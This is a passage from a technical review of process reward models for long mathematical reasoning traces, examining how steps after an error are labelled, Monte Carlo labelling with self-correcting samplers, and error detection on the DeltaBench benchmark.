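Steps 7 and 8 are useful training examples because they sound like self-correction but correct nothing. A PRM that rewarded phrases such as "let's recheck" would get both wrong. Under the first-error rule, the data would end at step 5, so a PRM would not learn from the failed checks or the successful one. Monte Carlo labelling might mark the false division as correct, since many completions from that point could recover. Noise-aware labelling methods are meant to prevent this. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) prompts a language model to read the rest of the trace and mark a step incorrect if the later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it.

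The two rules don't cover a step that follows an error without using it, for example when a side remark is false and the main argument continues. Under the definition in the paper's main text, such a step isn't wrong, because it doesn't build on the error. The prompt given to o1 is stricter and requires a label of 0 whenever an earlier step is wrong and the current one brings neither a correction nor a new idea.

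*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it. Seven errors concerned supplementary claims, and another seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two traces had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. If reasoning traces in mathematics are similar, Yang's prompt would mark a lot of sound reasoning as wrong. The study also found that raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, and that whether a repaired error counts depends on the marking scheme.

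Yang and colleagues asked people with bachelor's or graduate degrees to review o1's labels on the 800 test solutions. A label counted as accurate only if the reviewer accepted both the verdict and the stated reason. By this measure o1 was 96.3% accurate, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The difference is large enough to justify using a reasoning model as the annotator. However, the reviewers saw o1's verdict and reasons before judging the steps themselves, so o1's agreement with people who had labelled the steps independently might well be lower.

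### The retrained PRM

The researchers labelled about 1.7 million steps in this way and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. The problems came from the MATH training set and the 1983 to 2023 AIME exams. On the step-level test, the new PRM had recall of 0.806, precision of 0.850 and F1 of 0.828. If 60% of the steps are correct, as assumed before, it accepted about 21% of the wrong ones. It is the only PRM in the comparison that avoids both faults.

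Part of this lead comes from how closely the test resembles the new PRM's training data. The same model wrote the traces for both, o1 helped to label both, and both follow the same rules for steps after an error. The other PRMs were tested on unfamiliar text, divided into much longer steps than those in their training data. Yang and colleagues consider this difference in distribution a main reason the other PRMs did worse. They do not report the new PRM's results on the paired test sets, so there is no direct evidence that it closes the gap they started from.

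The best evidence that the PRM generalizes is a test on traces from another model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote 32 solutions to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The researchers kept ten solutions per problem, at most two of them correct, and had each PRM pick one. They ran the test twice, splitting the traces once at words that signal reflection and once at blank lines.

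| PRM | Split at reflection words | Split at blank lines |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| MathShepherd-7B | 0.267 | 0.300 |

Choosing at random would give 0.20 at most. The new PRM solved 16 of the 30 problems in one run and 15 in the other, while Qwen's PRM, the next best, solved 11 and 10. A lead of five problems on such a small set is encouraging but could partly be luck, and the two runs aren't independent because they use the same solutions. The lead can't come from familiarity with the writer's style or with the way the text was split, since both were new to the PRM. It could still come from the four decades of AIME problems in its training data, or from training on long traces of any kind, regardless of how the steps after an error were labeled.

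Larger models complicate the comparison further. Yang and colleagues trained PRMs from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own data and on the two public datasets. Choosing among 64 solutions with the PRM trained on PRM800K solved 81.0% of MATH problems, compared with 71.2% for the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the same data. If both PRMs chose from the same solutions, which the researchers don't state, the larger model added almost ten points without any new labels. With Math-Shepherd, the gain was only about one point. The 96.4% reported for the researchers' own data may be a misprint, because it is 15 points above the PRM800K result, while the lead on a set of olympiad problems was only about three points.

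### Cutting the same traces at the first error

To test what the labels after an error contribute, the researchers trained a PRM on each of three versions of the data. The first uses the full labels. The second has the same long traces but drops every label after the first error. The third is also cut at the first error, but adds solutions until it has as many labels as the first. The researchers then used each PRM to choose among N solutions by the score of the last step.

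| Problems | N | Cut at first error | Cut, with extra solutions | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 8 | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.786 |
| MATH500 | 16 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.776 |
| MATH500 | 32 | 0.776 | 0.792 | 0.786 |
| MATH500 | 64 | 0.780 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| AIME 2024 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| AIME 2024 | 32 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| AIME 2024 | 64 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.233 |

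With the same traces, the full labels are slightly better than the truncated ones. At N = 64 they score 1.2 points higher on MATH500, a difference of six problems. When the truncated data is topped up to the same number of labels, the advantage on MATH500 disappears, and the averages over the four rows are 0.786 for the topped-up data and 0.785 for the full labels. On AIME the full labels stay ahead, but each problem is worth 0.033, so the lead over the topped-up data is only one or two problems. Yang and colleagues attribute this lead to the greater need for reflection on hard problems. That is plausible, but the lead is too small to establish it.

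The full method scores 0.792 at N = 64 in this ablation but 0.816 in the paper's main results, probably because the ablation used a PRM trained on a subset of about 1 million steps instead of all 1.7 million. The researchers trained a PRM on such a subset for a separate comparison with Monte Carlo labels. Its scores at N = 8, 16 and 32 are 0.786, 0.776 and 0.786, exactly the values in the table above, though its score at N = 64 is slightly different, at 0.786. If the ablation did use the subset, the additional 0.7 million labels raised the number of MATH500 problems solved by 12, twice the gain from the labels after the first error.

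The kind of trace seems to matter even more. The PRM trained on long traces cut at the first error scored 0.780, while the one trained on PRM800K, which also stops at the first error but consists of short solutions, scored 0.712, a difference of 34 problems. The two datasets also differ in their problems, their annotators, the length of their steps and the model that wrote the solutions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to trace length or self-correction. But for ranking MATH500 solutions, labelling the steps after an error was clearly not the main source of the improvement.

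Even the six-problem gain from full labels may come from information about the final answer rather than from credit for corrections. The third rule in the prompt for o1 labels the last step by whether the final answer matches the key. In the truncated data, a trace with an error has no label on its last step unless the error occurs there. The full labels therefore add information about the outcome at the only step whose score best-of-N uses.

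However, Best-of-N is a poor test of labels in the middle of a trace. The effect of these labels should be clearest in the step-level test or in a search, where the PRM has to score each step as it appears. Yang and colleagues don't report results from either for the truncated versions.

Gan and colleagues, whose PRM estimates a separate repair probability for each step, did run such a comparison. They fixed the repair probability at zero during both training and use, so that an error could never be undone. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points in Best-of-N, close to the small effect in Yang's ablation, but by 3.3 points in beam search and 2.2 in reinforcement learning. They also checked the repair probabilities against a language model's judgments of about 10,000 pairs of consecutive steps. The probabilities were generally higher where a step repaired an error than where the error persisted.

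This supports the view that recovery matters more when a PRM guides the reasoning than when it ranks finished solutions. But removing repair also lowered the ProcessBench score by 1.3 points, even though nothing after the first error counts there. Removing it must therefore have made the PRM's other estimates worse too, which explains part of the loss.

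## Labels from sampled completions when the sampler corrects errors

Yang and colleagues relied on o1 to judge each step, but Monte Carlo labelling can label steps without a judge if the problems have known answers. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used this method to avoid human annotation, and many later developers have done the same. They cut a trace after step t and have a language model, here called the sampler, write K completions from that point. A program then compares each completion's final answer with the known answer.

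Let c_k be 1 if completion k reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. There are two common ways to turn these results into a label:

soft label = (c₁ + … + c_K) / K

hard label = max(c₁, …, c_K)

A step's soft label is the share of its sampled completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. At the last step there is nothing left to complete, so both labels depend only on whether the trace's answer is correct.

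### Two samplers, opposite labels

Take the six-step trace again, in which step 2 gives the false total of 53 and step 4 points out the double count. Suppose that one sampler never questions what it has already written, while another usually does. Both know how to count multiples of 15. Their hard labels would be:

| Sampler | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never corrects itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
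| Usually corrects itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When completions start after step 2, the first sampler accepts the incorrect total of 53 and every completion fails. It succeeds after step 4 because the mistake has already been pointed out in the trace. The second sampler reaches the correct answer, 47, from any step because it corrects the total itself.

The first row is identical to the labels that give credit for correction. Monte Carlo labelling can therefore mark the steps after an error sensibly, but only if the sampler rarely corrects the error. A reasoning model is the natural choice for completing another reasoning model's trace, but it is also the kind of sampler most likely to correct the error, so that the labels don't show it.

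Both rows correctly estimate whether the trace can still succeed. The 1 for step 2 is a mistake only if the developer reads it as a judgment of whether the step itself is correct.

Hard labels make the problem worse. If the second sampler repaired the total in only a quarter of its completions, at least one of eight would still succeed with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. Drawing more completions makes mislabeling more likely. If a sampler repairs the error one time in ten, the false step is labeled correct 57% of the time with eight completions and 97% of the time with 32. The soft label would be about 0.1, which is better, but a sound step in a problem that the sampler rarely solves would also get about 0.1, so neither kind of label reliably distinguishes a repaired error from a sound step in a hard problem.

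### Errors in both directions

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured these mistakes on ProcessBench, where experts had marked the first error in each solution. They had four Llama and Qwen models write eight completions per step, and labeled the first step from which no completion reached the correct answer as the error. They also measured how often each model solved each problem in 16 attempts from scratch.

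Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on problems that the sampler seldom solved, where it failed even from a correct beginning. Labels that placed the error too late, or missed it, were concentrated on problems that the sampler usually solved when it was the stronger Qwen model, which Ding and colleagues attribute to that model's better error correction. With Llama, they were spread more evenly. A stronger sampler is therefore less likely to place an error too early, but it is still prone to placing it too late or missing it.

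*SCAN* mainly corrects for differences in ability. It divides a step's soft score by the sampler's success rate on the bare problem and caps the result at 1. Because a success rate is never above 1, this can raise a score but not lower it. The method uses these adjusted scores only near the first step from which every completion fails, and the second row of the table has no such step. If the sampler usually solves a problem, the method also treats solutions with right answers as correct throughout, without labelling their steps. This saves a lot of computation, and Ding and colleagues found few hidden errors in such solutions on ProcessBench. On long traces that correct themselves, however, this shortcut would count every corrected error as a correct step. The reported gain on ProcessBench is large, from 19.9 to 59.1 F1, but it is for finding first errors in short solutions.

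Zhang and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the same 860,000 solutions. They also trained a PRM on PRM800K, which has human labels for a different set of solutions.

| Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9 |

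The order reverses between the two columns. That fits the distinction between a step's chance of leading to the right answer and whether the step itself is correct, but the Best-of-8 differences are small, and majority voting scored 66.2, higher than all three.

The F1 of 40.1 also obscures a gap between easy and hard problems. On the grade-school subset, the Monte Carlo PRM accepted 91.2% of the error-free solutions. On OlympiadBench it accepted only 41.3%, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 97.1%. The sampler's failures on hard problems probably trained the Monte Carlo PRM to reject sound steps in them. The labels can therefore cause a PRM to reject correct solutions even when no trace contains a corrected error.

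Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels put the error at the same step, about 40% of the data. The PRM trained on these solutions found errors about as well as the judge-trained one. But for traces like the six-step example, it never gets a label for the correction. If the sampler corrects the error, the Monte Carlo labels mark no error while the judge marks one at step 2, so the filter discards the whole trace. If the sampler doesn't correct it, both put the error at step 2 and the trace stays, but the developers then delete steps 3 to 6 under the first-error rule.

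### How much depends on the sampler

Yang and colleagues measured how much the labels for long traces depend on the sampler. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same long chains of thought, so both had examples of self-correction to imitate. They then used each model to produce hard labels for 1,000 of the Qwen model's solutions. The two sets of labels agreed on 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower for solutions with more steps.

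How bad 79% agreement is depends on how often each sampler labels a step correct, which the paper doesn't report. Two samplers that each marked a random 88% of steps correct would also agree on about 79%. If the labels were more evenly split, the same figure would mean a good deal of real agreement. The Llama model was much weaker at solving problems, so many of the disagreements may be over sound steps from which it failed to reach the answer, rather than errors that only one model repaired. This could also explain why agreement falls with length, since longer solutions usually belong to harder problems. Still, at least a fifth of the labels would change with a different sampler, even though the trace stayed the same.

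The method also takes much more computation on long traces. If a trace has T steps and each completion is about as long as the part it replaces, labelling the trace requires generating roughly K · T(T − 1)/2 steps of new text. Doubling the number of steps, as happens between Yang's MATH500 and AIME traces, multiplies the work by about four. For their comparison, Yang and colleagues sampled eight completions for each of almost a million steps. This took about 23,040 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, or around 83 seconds per label. They describe labelling with o1 as much more efficient but give no comparable figure.

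They trained one PRM on these labels and another on o1's labels for the same solutions, then used both for Best-of-N on MATH500.

| Writer of the solutions | N | Monte Carlo labels | o1 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8 | 0.752 | 0.786 |
| Qwen | 64 | 0.760 | 0.786 |
| Llama | 8 | 0.386 | 0.466 |
| Llama | 64 | 0.436 | 0.518 |

At N = 64, Best-of-N solved 13 more problems with the PRM trained on o1's labels than with the other PRM when Qwen wrote the solutions, and 41 more when Llama did. The comparison is fairly clean because both PRMs learned from the same traces, and both sets of labels mark the last step, whose score decides Best-of-N, by whether the answer is right. The advantage must then come mostly from the labels on earlier steps, which shape how the PRM processes a trace.

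The larger gap for Llama fits the idea that the Monte Carlo labels reflected the Qwen sampler's abilities, since an error that Qwen would correct can lead Llama to a wrong answer. But Llama's candidates also included more wrong answers, so a better PRM had more room to improve the results anyway. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of accepting fewer errors from the effect of rejecting fewer sound steps, and o1's labels should reduce both kinds of mistake.

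### Withdrawing credit from a repaired step

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a correction aimed specifically at samplers that repair errors. The researchers keep the completions but check how each one succeeded. For every completion that starts after step t and reaches the right answer, a language model reads the problem, the earlier steps, step t and the completion. If it finds that the completion had to fix a flaw in step t, the completion counts as a failure for that step. Let R_k(t) be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The hard label becomes

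hard label = max over k of c_k · (1 − R_k(t))

Suppose that in the six-step trace, six of the second sampler's eight completions after step 2 reach 47 and two stop at 53. All six that reach 47 had to revise the total, so they no longer count, and step 2 gets a label of 0. The completions after step 4 build on that step without revising it, so its label stays 1.

Step 3, the remark that just over half of the numbers qualify, could get either label. It is false, but it follows from step 2, and a completion may correct the total without mentioning the remark. Under the prompt, the checking model decides whether the flaw "originated in or was caused by" the step under review. This flaw originated in step 2, so the label for step 3 depends on how the model interprets that phrase.

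With hard labels, the check also has to be very reliable, since one missed repair is enough to set the label back to 1. If the checking model misses one repair in ten, it catches all six only 53% of the time. Soft labels would be less affected, because a single miss would raise the label only from 0 to 0.125.

For training, the researchers generated 128,000 traces, about a million steps, with ordinary Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight completions per step, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did the checking. They tested the same combination on part of PRM800K, which has human labels. The check raised the accuracy of the Monte Carlo labels from 66.5% to 69.3% and their F1 from 0.671 to 0.729, but almost a third of the labels were still wrong. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K as a whole are correct. The paper doesn't give the share for the part tested, but if it was similar, marking every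 step correct would have been more accurate than using the checked labels.

The effect on the trained PRM was much larger. With the same traces, the check raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. (The printed F1 values don't quite match the accuracies beside them, which imply averages of about 31 and 47.) Those accuracies show where the gain came from:

| Subset | Errors located, without check | With check | Error-free solutions accepted, without check | With check |
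|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 33.2% | 55.6% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| MATH | 21.5% | 41.9% | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.6% | 22.5% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 12.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% | 55.7% |

With the filter, the PRM got much better at locating errors and barely changed on error-free solutions, as expected from a filter that can only change a 1 to a 0. In Best-of-8 with solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 71.5 without the filter to 74.7 with it. Taking a single answer from the model scored 72.7, which is better than using the PRM without the filter.

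It is less certain that detecting self-correction explains the result. The prompt instructs the checking model primarily to decide whether the step is correct, and only then to look for revisions, so the model could often reject a false step without using the completion. The paper lacks a control in which the same model judges the steps without seeing the completions, which would show how much the completions contribute.

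The check doesn't correct the opposite mistake, where a sound step gets a 0 because the sampler failed later. To address this, the researchers use noise-aware iterative training. They train a PRM on the corrected labels, score every step with it, replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold, and then retrain. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For example, a sound step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.85 would be labelled 0.85 in the next round.

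The procedure cannot distinguish a wrong label from a wrong score. If the PRM gives the false total 0.60, the procedure replaces the reflection check's correct label of 0 with 0.60. The researchers argue that little noise remains after the check, so a large disagreement between label and score more often means that the label is wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the 69.3% accuracy they report. Even so, the iterations raised the ProcessBench average from 44.3 to 57.4 and Best-of-8 accuracy from 74.7 to 75.9, about the same as majority voting (75.8).

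In one worked case from the paper, a solution factors 10101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The plain Monte Carlo PRM scores this step at 88.9 out of 100, the PRM trained with the check at 42.6, and the final PRM at 35.8. The latter two also score every later step below 50, which is reasonable here because the solution never corrects the mistake and ends with the wrong answer. The paper has no similar case in which the solution later factors 481, so it doesn't show whether the scores would recover.

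### Why one remedy doesn't replace the other

Yang and colleagues' Error Cessation rule gives credit to the step that makes a correction, and the reflection check removes credit from the step that needed correcting. In the six-step trace, these are steps 4 and 2, so a dataset can use both methods without contradiction. Error Cessation applies to corrections in the trace itself, while the check uses corrections in the sampled completions. If a trace never corrects its double count and answers 53, Error Cessation has no correction to reward, but the check can still give the false total a label of 0.

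Using the check alone could make one of the two failures worse. With a self-correcting sampler and no check, the six-step trace stays whole in the training data, with a wrong label on step 2 and the right labels on steps 4 to 6. Once the check changes the label on step 2 to 0, a developer who follows the first-error rule will cut the trace there. The PRM then learns to reject the false total but loses the example of a sound step after an error. To teach the PRM both, the developer has to correct the label on step 2 and keep the labels after it.

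A good enough judge can do both jobs in one reading, as o1 did when it marked the failed rechecks wrong and the successful one correct. Sampling first may allow a weaker judge, because finding a subtle error in a long trace is difficult. If a completion contains the correction "the total counts six numbers twice", the judge only has to match it to the step. But this requires up to eight completions and eight checks for every step, when the compute needed for sampling already grows with roughly the square of the trace's length.

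## DeltaBench: finding errors in R1, QwQ and Gemini traces

DeltaBench, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 1,236 traces from three widely used reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. People labelled the whole of each trace, including everything after the first error. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, tested PRMs on traces from a model they had trained themselves, with labels drafted by o1. In DeltaBench, 562 traces are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 on general reasoning such as logic puzzles. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

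### Sections instead of steps

Splitting the traces at blank lines gives an average of 157 steps per trace, too many for people to label one by one. DeltaBench therefore uses GPT-4 to group consecutive steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, such as checking a calculation. An average trace has 16 sections of about nine steps each.

Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees answered four questions about every section: whether it introduces a new strategy, whether it helps to reach the right answer, whether it contains an error, and whether it contains a reflection and, if so, whether the reflection is correct. For a wrong section, they also noted the step where the error begins and wrote a correction. In one example, a model has to find the probability that 1, x and y can be the sides of a triangle, where x and y are random numbers between 0 and 3. In the fourth section, the model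 restates three inequalities correctly, then claims in step 21 that x + y > 1 always holds, which is false if x and y are both 0.3. The annotators marked this section as both useful and wrong.

Three annotators agreed on correctness with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can consistently label what follows an error, at least with labels this coarse, which weakens one argument for the first-error rule.

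DeltaBench's coarse sections are a drawback for studying corrected errors, because a section counts as wrong if it contains any error. The six-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5 would fit into one section, and annotators following the definition literally would mark it wrong even though it ends with the right answer. A PRM would then seem to have missed an error if the section were scored by its last step (0.95), but to have found it if the section were scored by its lowest step (0.20). He and colleagues report one score per section but don't explain how they obtained it from a PRM that scores steps.

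DeltaBench also filtered its traces before annotation, using automatic checks of the final answers to keep those likely to contain errors. In mathematics, 72% of the 7,534 generated traces had a right answer. The filtering made DeltaBench less likely to include traces in which a model makes an error, fixes it and answers correctly, the traces that matter most here. DeltaBench mainly tests whether PRMs notice errors in long traces, and is much less informative about whether they accept sound reasoning after a correction.

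### Low scores, and not only in unfamiliar subjects

The researchers tested six PRMs and a range of critics, which are general language models prompted to list every wrong section in a trace. Recall is the share of wrong sections that a model flags, and precision is the share of flagged sections that are wrong. Yang and colleagues computed both for correct steps, so their values aren't comparable with these. F1 combines precision and recall for each trace, and the table gives averages over traces, in percent.

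| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 11.7 | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data | 9.6 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo (best critic) | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |

Even the best PRM missed more than two thirds of the wrong sections. Its developers trained it on mathematics, but its F1 was lower there (29.6) than in science (31.1) or general reasoning (34.2). Only programming was lower, at 23.8. The subjects may differ in how common or obvious the errors are, but the difficulty probably comes from something the traces share, such as their style or the way the researchers divided and scored them, rather than from unfamiliar subjects.

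A larger model didn't help either, as Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM did slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller PRM had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors but only 22 on strategy errors, where the reasoning model chooses an unsuitable approach. This weakness on strategy errors matters for corrected errors because a reasoning model often fixes a bad strategy by dropping it and starting again, without stating what was wrong.

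On DeltaBench, o1-preview had an F1 of only 27.0, compared with 30.9 for GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues used the finished o1 for labelling, and their reviewers rated its labels far above GPT-4o's. Among other differences between the tasks, the finished o1 was probably a better judge than the preview, and Yang's prompt included the correct answer. But Yang's reviewers saw the models' verdicts before rating them, whereas DeltaBench's labels were made by people who hadn't seen the critics' verdicts. The low score is therefore a reason to treat o1's high rating with some caution.

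Reasoning models seem even worse at labeling their own traces. DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 0.33 on traces from other models and 0.21 on its own.

### A threshold that can flag nothing

Part of the gap between the PRMs comes from how the researchers turned scores into verdicts. They took all of a PRM's scores on DeltaBench, computed the mean µ and the standard deviation σ, and flagged every section with a score below

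t = µ − σ

PRM scores often don't follow a bell curve; if they did, this would flag about 16% of the sections. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to half of all sections and 0.1 to the other half, which includes all the wrong sections. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.1 and no section falls below it. The F1 is 0, although a cut-off of 0.5 would catch every error.

Something like this probably happened to the Skywork PRMs. Flagging 16% of sections at random would find about 16% of the wrong ones, but the 7-billion-parameter model found 2.5%. Its ranking of sections, discussed below, is well above chance, so probably almost no scores fell below the threshold. That would happen if µ − σ was close to 0, which for scores between 0 and 1 requires a mean of about 0.5 or lower. The model may therefore have given low scores to a large share of all sections, including sound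 ones, which would agree with its strictness on Yang's long traces. Its F1 of 2.2 may thus result from rejecting too much rather than from accepting every error.

The DeltaBench researchers chose this threshold because they doubted that one set on short solutions would carry over to long traces. ProcessBench uses the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on its grade-school subset. The DeltaBench researchers argue that such a cut-off may be unreliable for their traces, which are long and very different from that data. If PRM scores do shift on long traces, the old cut-off will give misleading verdicts even if the PRM still ranks the steps well. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure it. They don't report results with a cut-off from ProcessBench or compare a PRM's scores on short and long solutions. The appendix they refer to for details tests a different cut-off, which also comes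 from the DeltaBench scores.

That second cut-off is the value below which the lowest 5% of a PRM's scores fall. The next table compares the results.

| PRM | F1, mean minus one standard deviation | F1, lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 12.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data | 9.5 | 29.7 |
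| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 2.2 | 23.5 |

The best PRM's F1 is 13 times that of the worst under the first rule but only twice as high under the second, where Qwen's smaller PRM also scores above GPT-4-turbo's 40.8. The researchers consider the second results an overestimate, because the rule forces every PRM to flag a fixed proportion of sections. This objection is fair because all or nearly all of the traces contain an error, so a rule that guarantees many flags does well on DeltaBench but would raise false alarms on sound traces. However, the first rule also depends on the test scores, and it can lower a PRM's F1 merely because of how those scores are distributed.

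The 5% can't be a share of sections, although the description implies that it is. With 16 sections per trace, the rule would flag an average of only 0.8 sections per trace. Qwen's smaller PRM had a recall of 73.9% under this rule, so at least 74% of the traces would need a correct flag. That would leave almost no room for false flags, yet the PRM's precision was only 39.8%. The researchers may have taken the lowest 5% of step scores and flagged any section containing such a step, which would mark several sections per trace. The two columns would then differ in more than the cut-off. In either case, a PRM's F1 on DeltaBench depends heavily on the rule for flagging sections, which isn't part of the PRM.

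*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) tabulates results for many PRMs, including DeltaBench figures from another protocol that scores wrong and correct steps separately. The Math-Shepherd PRM caught 98.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 7.7% of the correct ones, so it rejected nearly everything. It was also strict in Yang's step-level test. These percentages can't be compared with the F1 values above, but they show whether a PRM is too strict or too permissive, which a single F1 for wrong sections doesn't.

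### Ranking the sections of one trace

The researchers also used a measure that needs no threshold. They sorted the sections of each trace by score and took the k lowest. If S_k is this set and E is the set of wrong sections, then

HitRate@k = |S_k ∩ E| / min(k, |E|)

With k = 1 the denominator is 1, so HitRate@1 is the share of traces in which the lowest-scored section is wrong.

| PRM | HitRate@1 | HitRate@3 | HitRate@5 |
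|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.2% | 69.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 41.1% | 62.7% | 75.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data | 12.6% | 48.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data | 9.0% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 31.9% | 53.8% | 69.2% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 31.6% | 52.6% | 69.2% |

Picking five sections at random from a 16-section trace with at most five wrong sections would score about 31% on the last measure. All six PRMs score far higher, including the Skywork models that seemed to detect nothing.

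Ranking looks better than thresholding partly because it is an easier task. It doesn't require determining how many sections are wrong, and at k = 1 it only requires finding one of them. But ranking also avoids a real problem with thresholding, because scores can be higher overall in one trace than in another. Suppose a PRM scores three sections of one trace at 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, and three sections of another at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.45. If the middle section is wrong in both, ranking the sections within each trace finds both errors. No single threshold separates the wrong sections from the sound ones, because the wrong section in the first trace (0.60) scores higher than both sound sections in the second (0.50 and 0.45).

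Oddly, the Llama-based PRMs have a very low HitRate@1, but their hit rate rises steeply at k = 3. The researchers also counted where the first wrong section came when each trace's sections were ranked by score. The PRM trained on DeepSeek data gave that section the lowest score in 121 traces and the second lowest in 298, while the Qwen and Skywork models most often gave it the lowest. The Llama-based PRMs must often give their lowest score to a section that isn't wrong, perhaps the opening one, which tends to restate the problem. The paper doesn't investigate this.

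For Qwen's smaller PRM, the first wrong section had the lowest score in 432 traces, or 35%. Since its HitRate@1 is 49%, the lowest score went to a later wrong section in another 14% and to a sound section in about half of the traces. The published results don't show how many of those sound sections came after an error. If most did, the PRM would be giving good reasoning low scores because of an earlier mistake, but if they were spread evenly, it would just be inaccurate.

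### Flat scores on longer traces

DeltaBench can also be used to check whether length itself is the problem, because He and colleagues plotted F1 against the number of tokens in a trace, up to about 10,000. The critics did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000, while the PRMs stayed roughly level. The researchers attribute the difference to PRMs scoring the sections one after another, whereas critics have to process the whole output at once.

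The explanation is only partly convincing. A PRM scoring a late section normally has all the earlier text in its input, so it still has to process a long context even though it scores sections one at a time. But it doesn't have to list every error in a single reply, which may be the task that becomes harder for the critics.

A flat curve is also weak evidence if the scores are low to begin with. Four of the five PRMs in the plot have an overall F1 of 12 or less, and the Skywork models, at 2 to 3, could hardly score lower on longer traces. Only Qwen's smaller PRM scored high enough for a decline to be clearly visible, and it didn't show one. These results count against the idea that PRMs work well on traces of moderate length and then fail as the context grows.

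A stable F1 across trace lengths doesn't show that length has no effect on the scores. If a PRM's scores drifted downwards as a trace went on, the fixed threshold would flag more sections in long traces than in short ones. Recall would rise and precision would fall, so F1 could stay the same. Longer traces may also contain a larger share of wrong sections, which would raise F1 even if sections were flagged at random. A better test would plot the scores of sound sections against the amount of text before them, ideally after shortening some traces without changing their content.

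Lee and colleagues found that PRMs do struggle with longer traces, but they evaluated PRMs on whole solutions. A single low step score can give the whole trace a low score, and a longer trace has more steps that might receive one. DeltaBench evaluates each section separately, so it wouldn't show this effect, and the two findings are compatible.

### Reflections that corrected nothing

The reflection labels show why a PRM can't raise a score just because a trace shows signs of self-correction. The researchers report that about 67.8% of the reflections in the traces were useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer. However, the chart behind this number counts traces, and shows that 67.8% of them had no effective reflection. A trace with ten reflections, only one of them effective, would fall into the other 32.2%. The share of individual reflections that were useless could therefore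 be higher than 67.8%.

The share of traces without an effective reflection was 62.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 66.0% for QwQ and 74.0% for Gemini. By subject, it ranged from 65.0% in mathematics to 73.7% in science.

These rates don't apply to reasoning models in general. He and colleagues say that this analysis included questions the models had answered correctly, but not how many. They chose traces for annotation that were likely to contain errors, so unsuccessful reflections are probably overrepresented. The definition of an effective reflection is also ambiguous. Annotators recorded whether a reflection was correct, while the paper's summary defines an effective reflection as one that leads to the right answer. A reflection can meet the first definition but not the second if it correctly fixes one mistake and the model still fails because of another.

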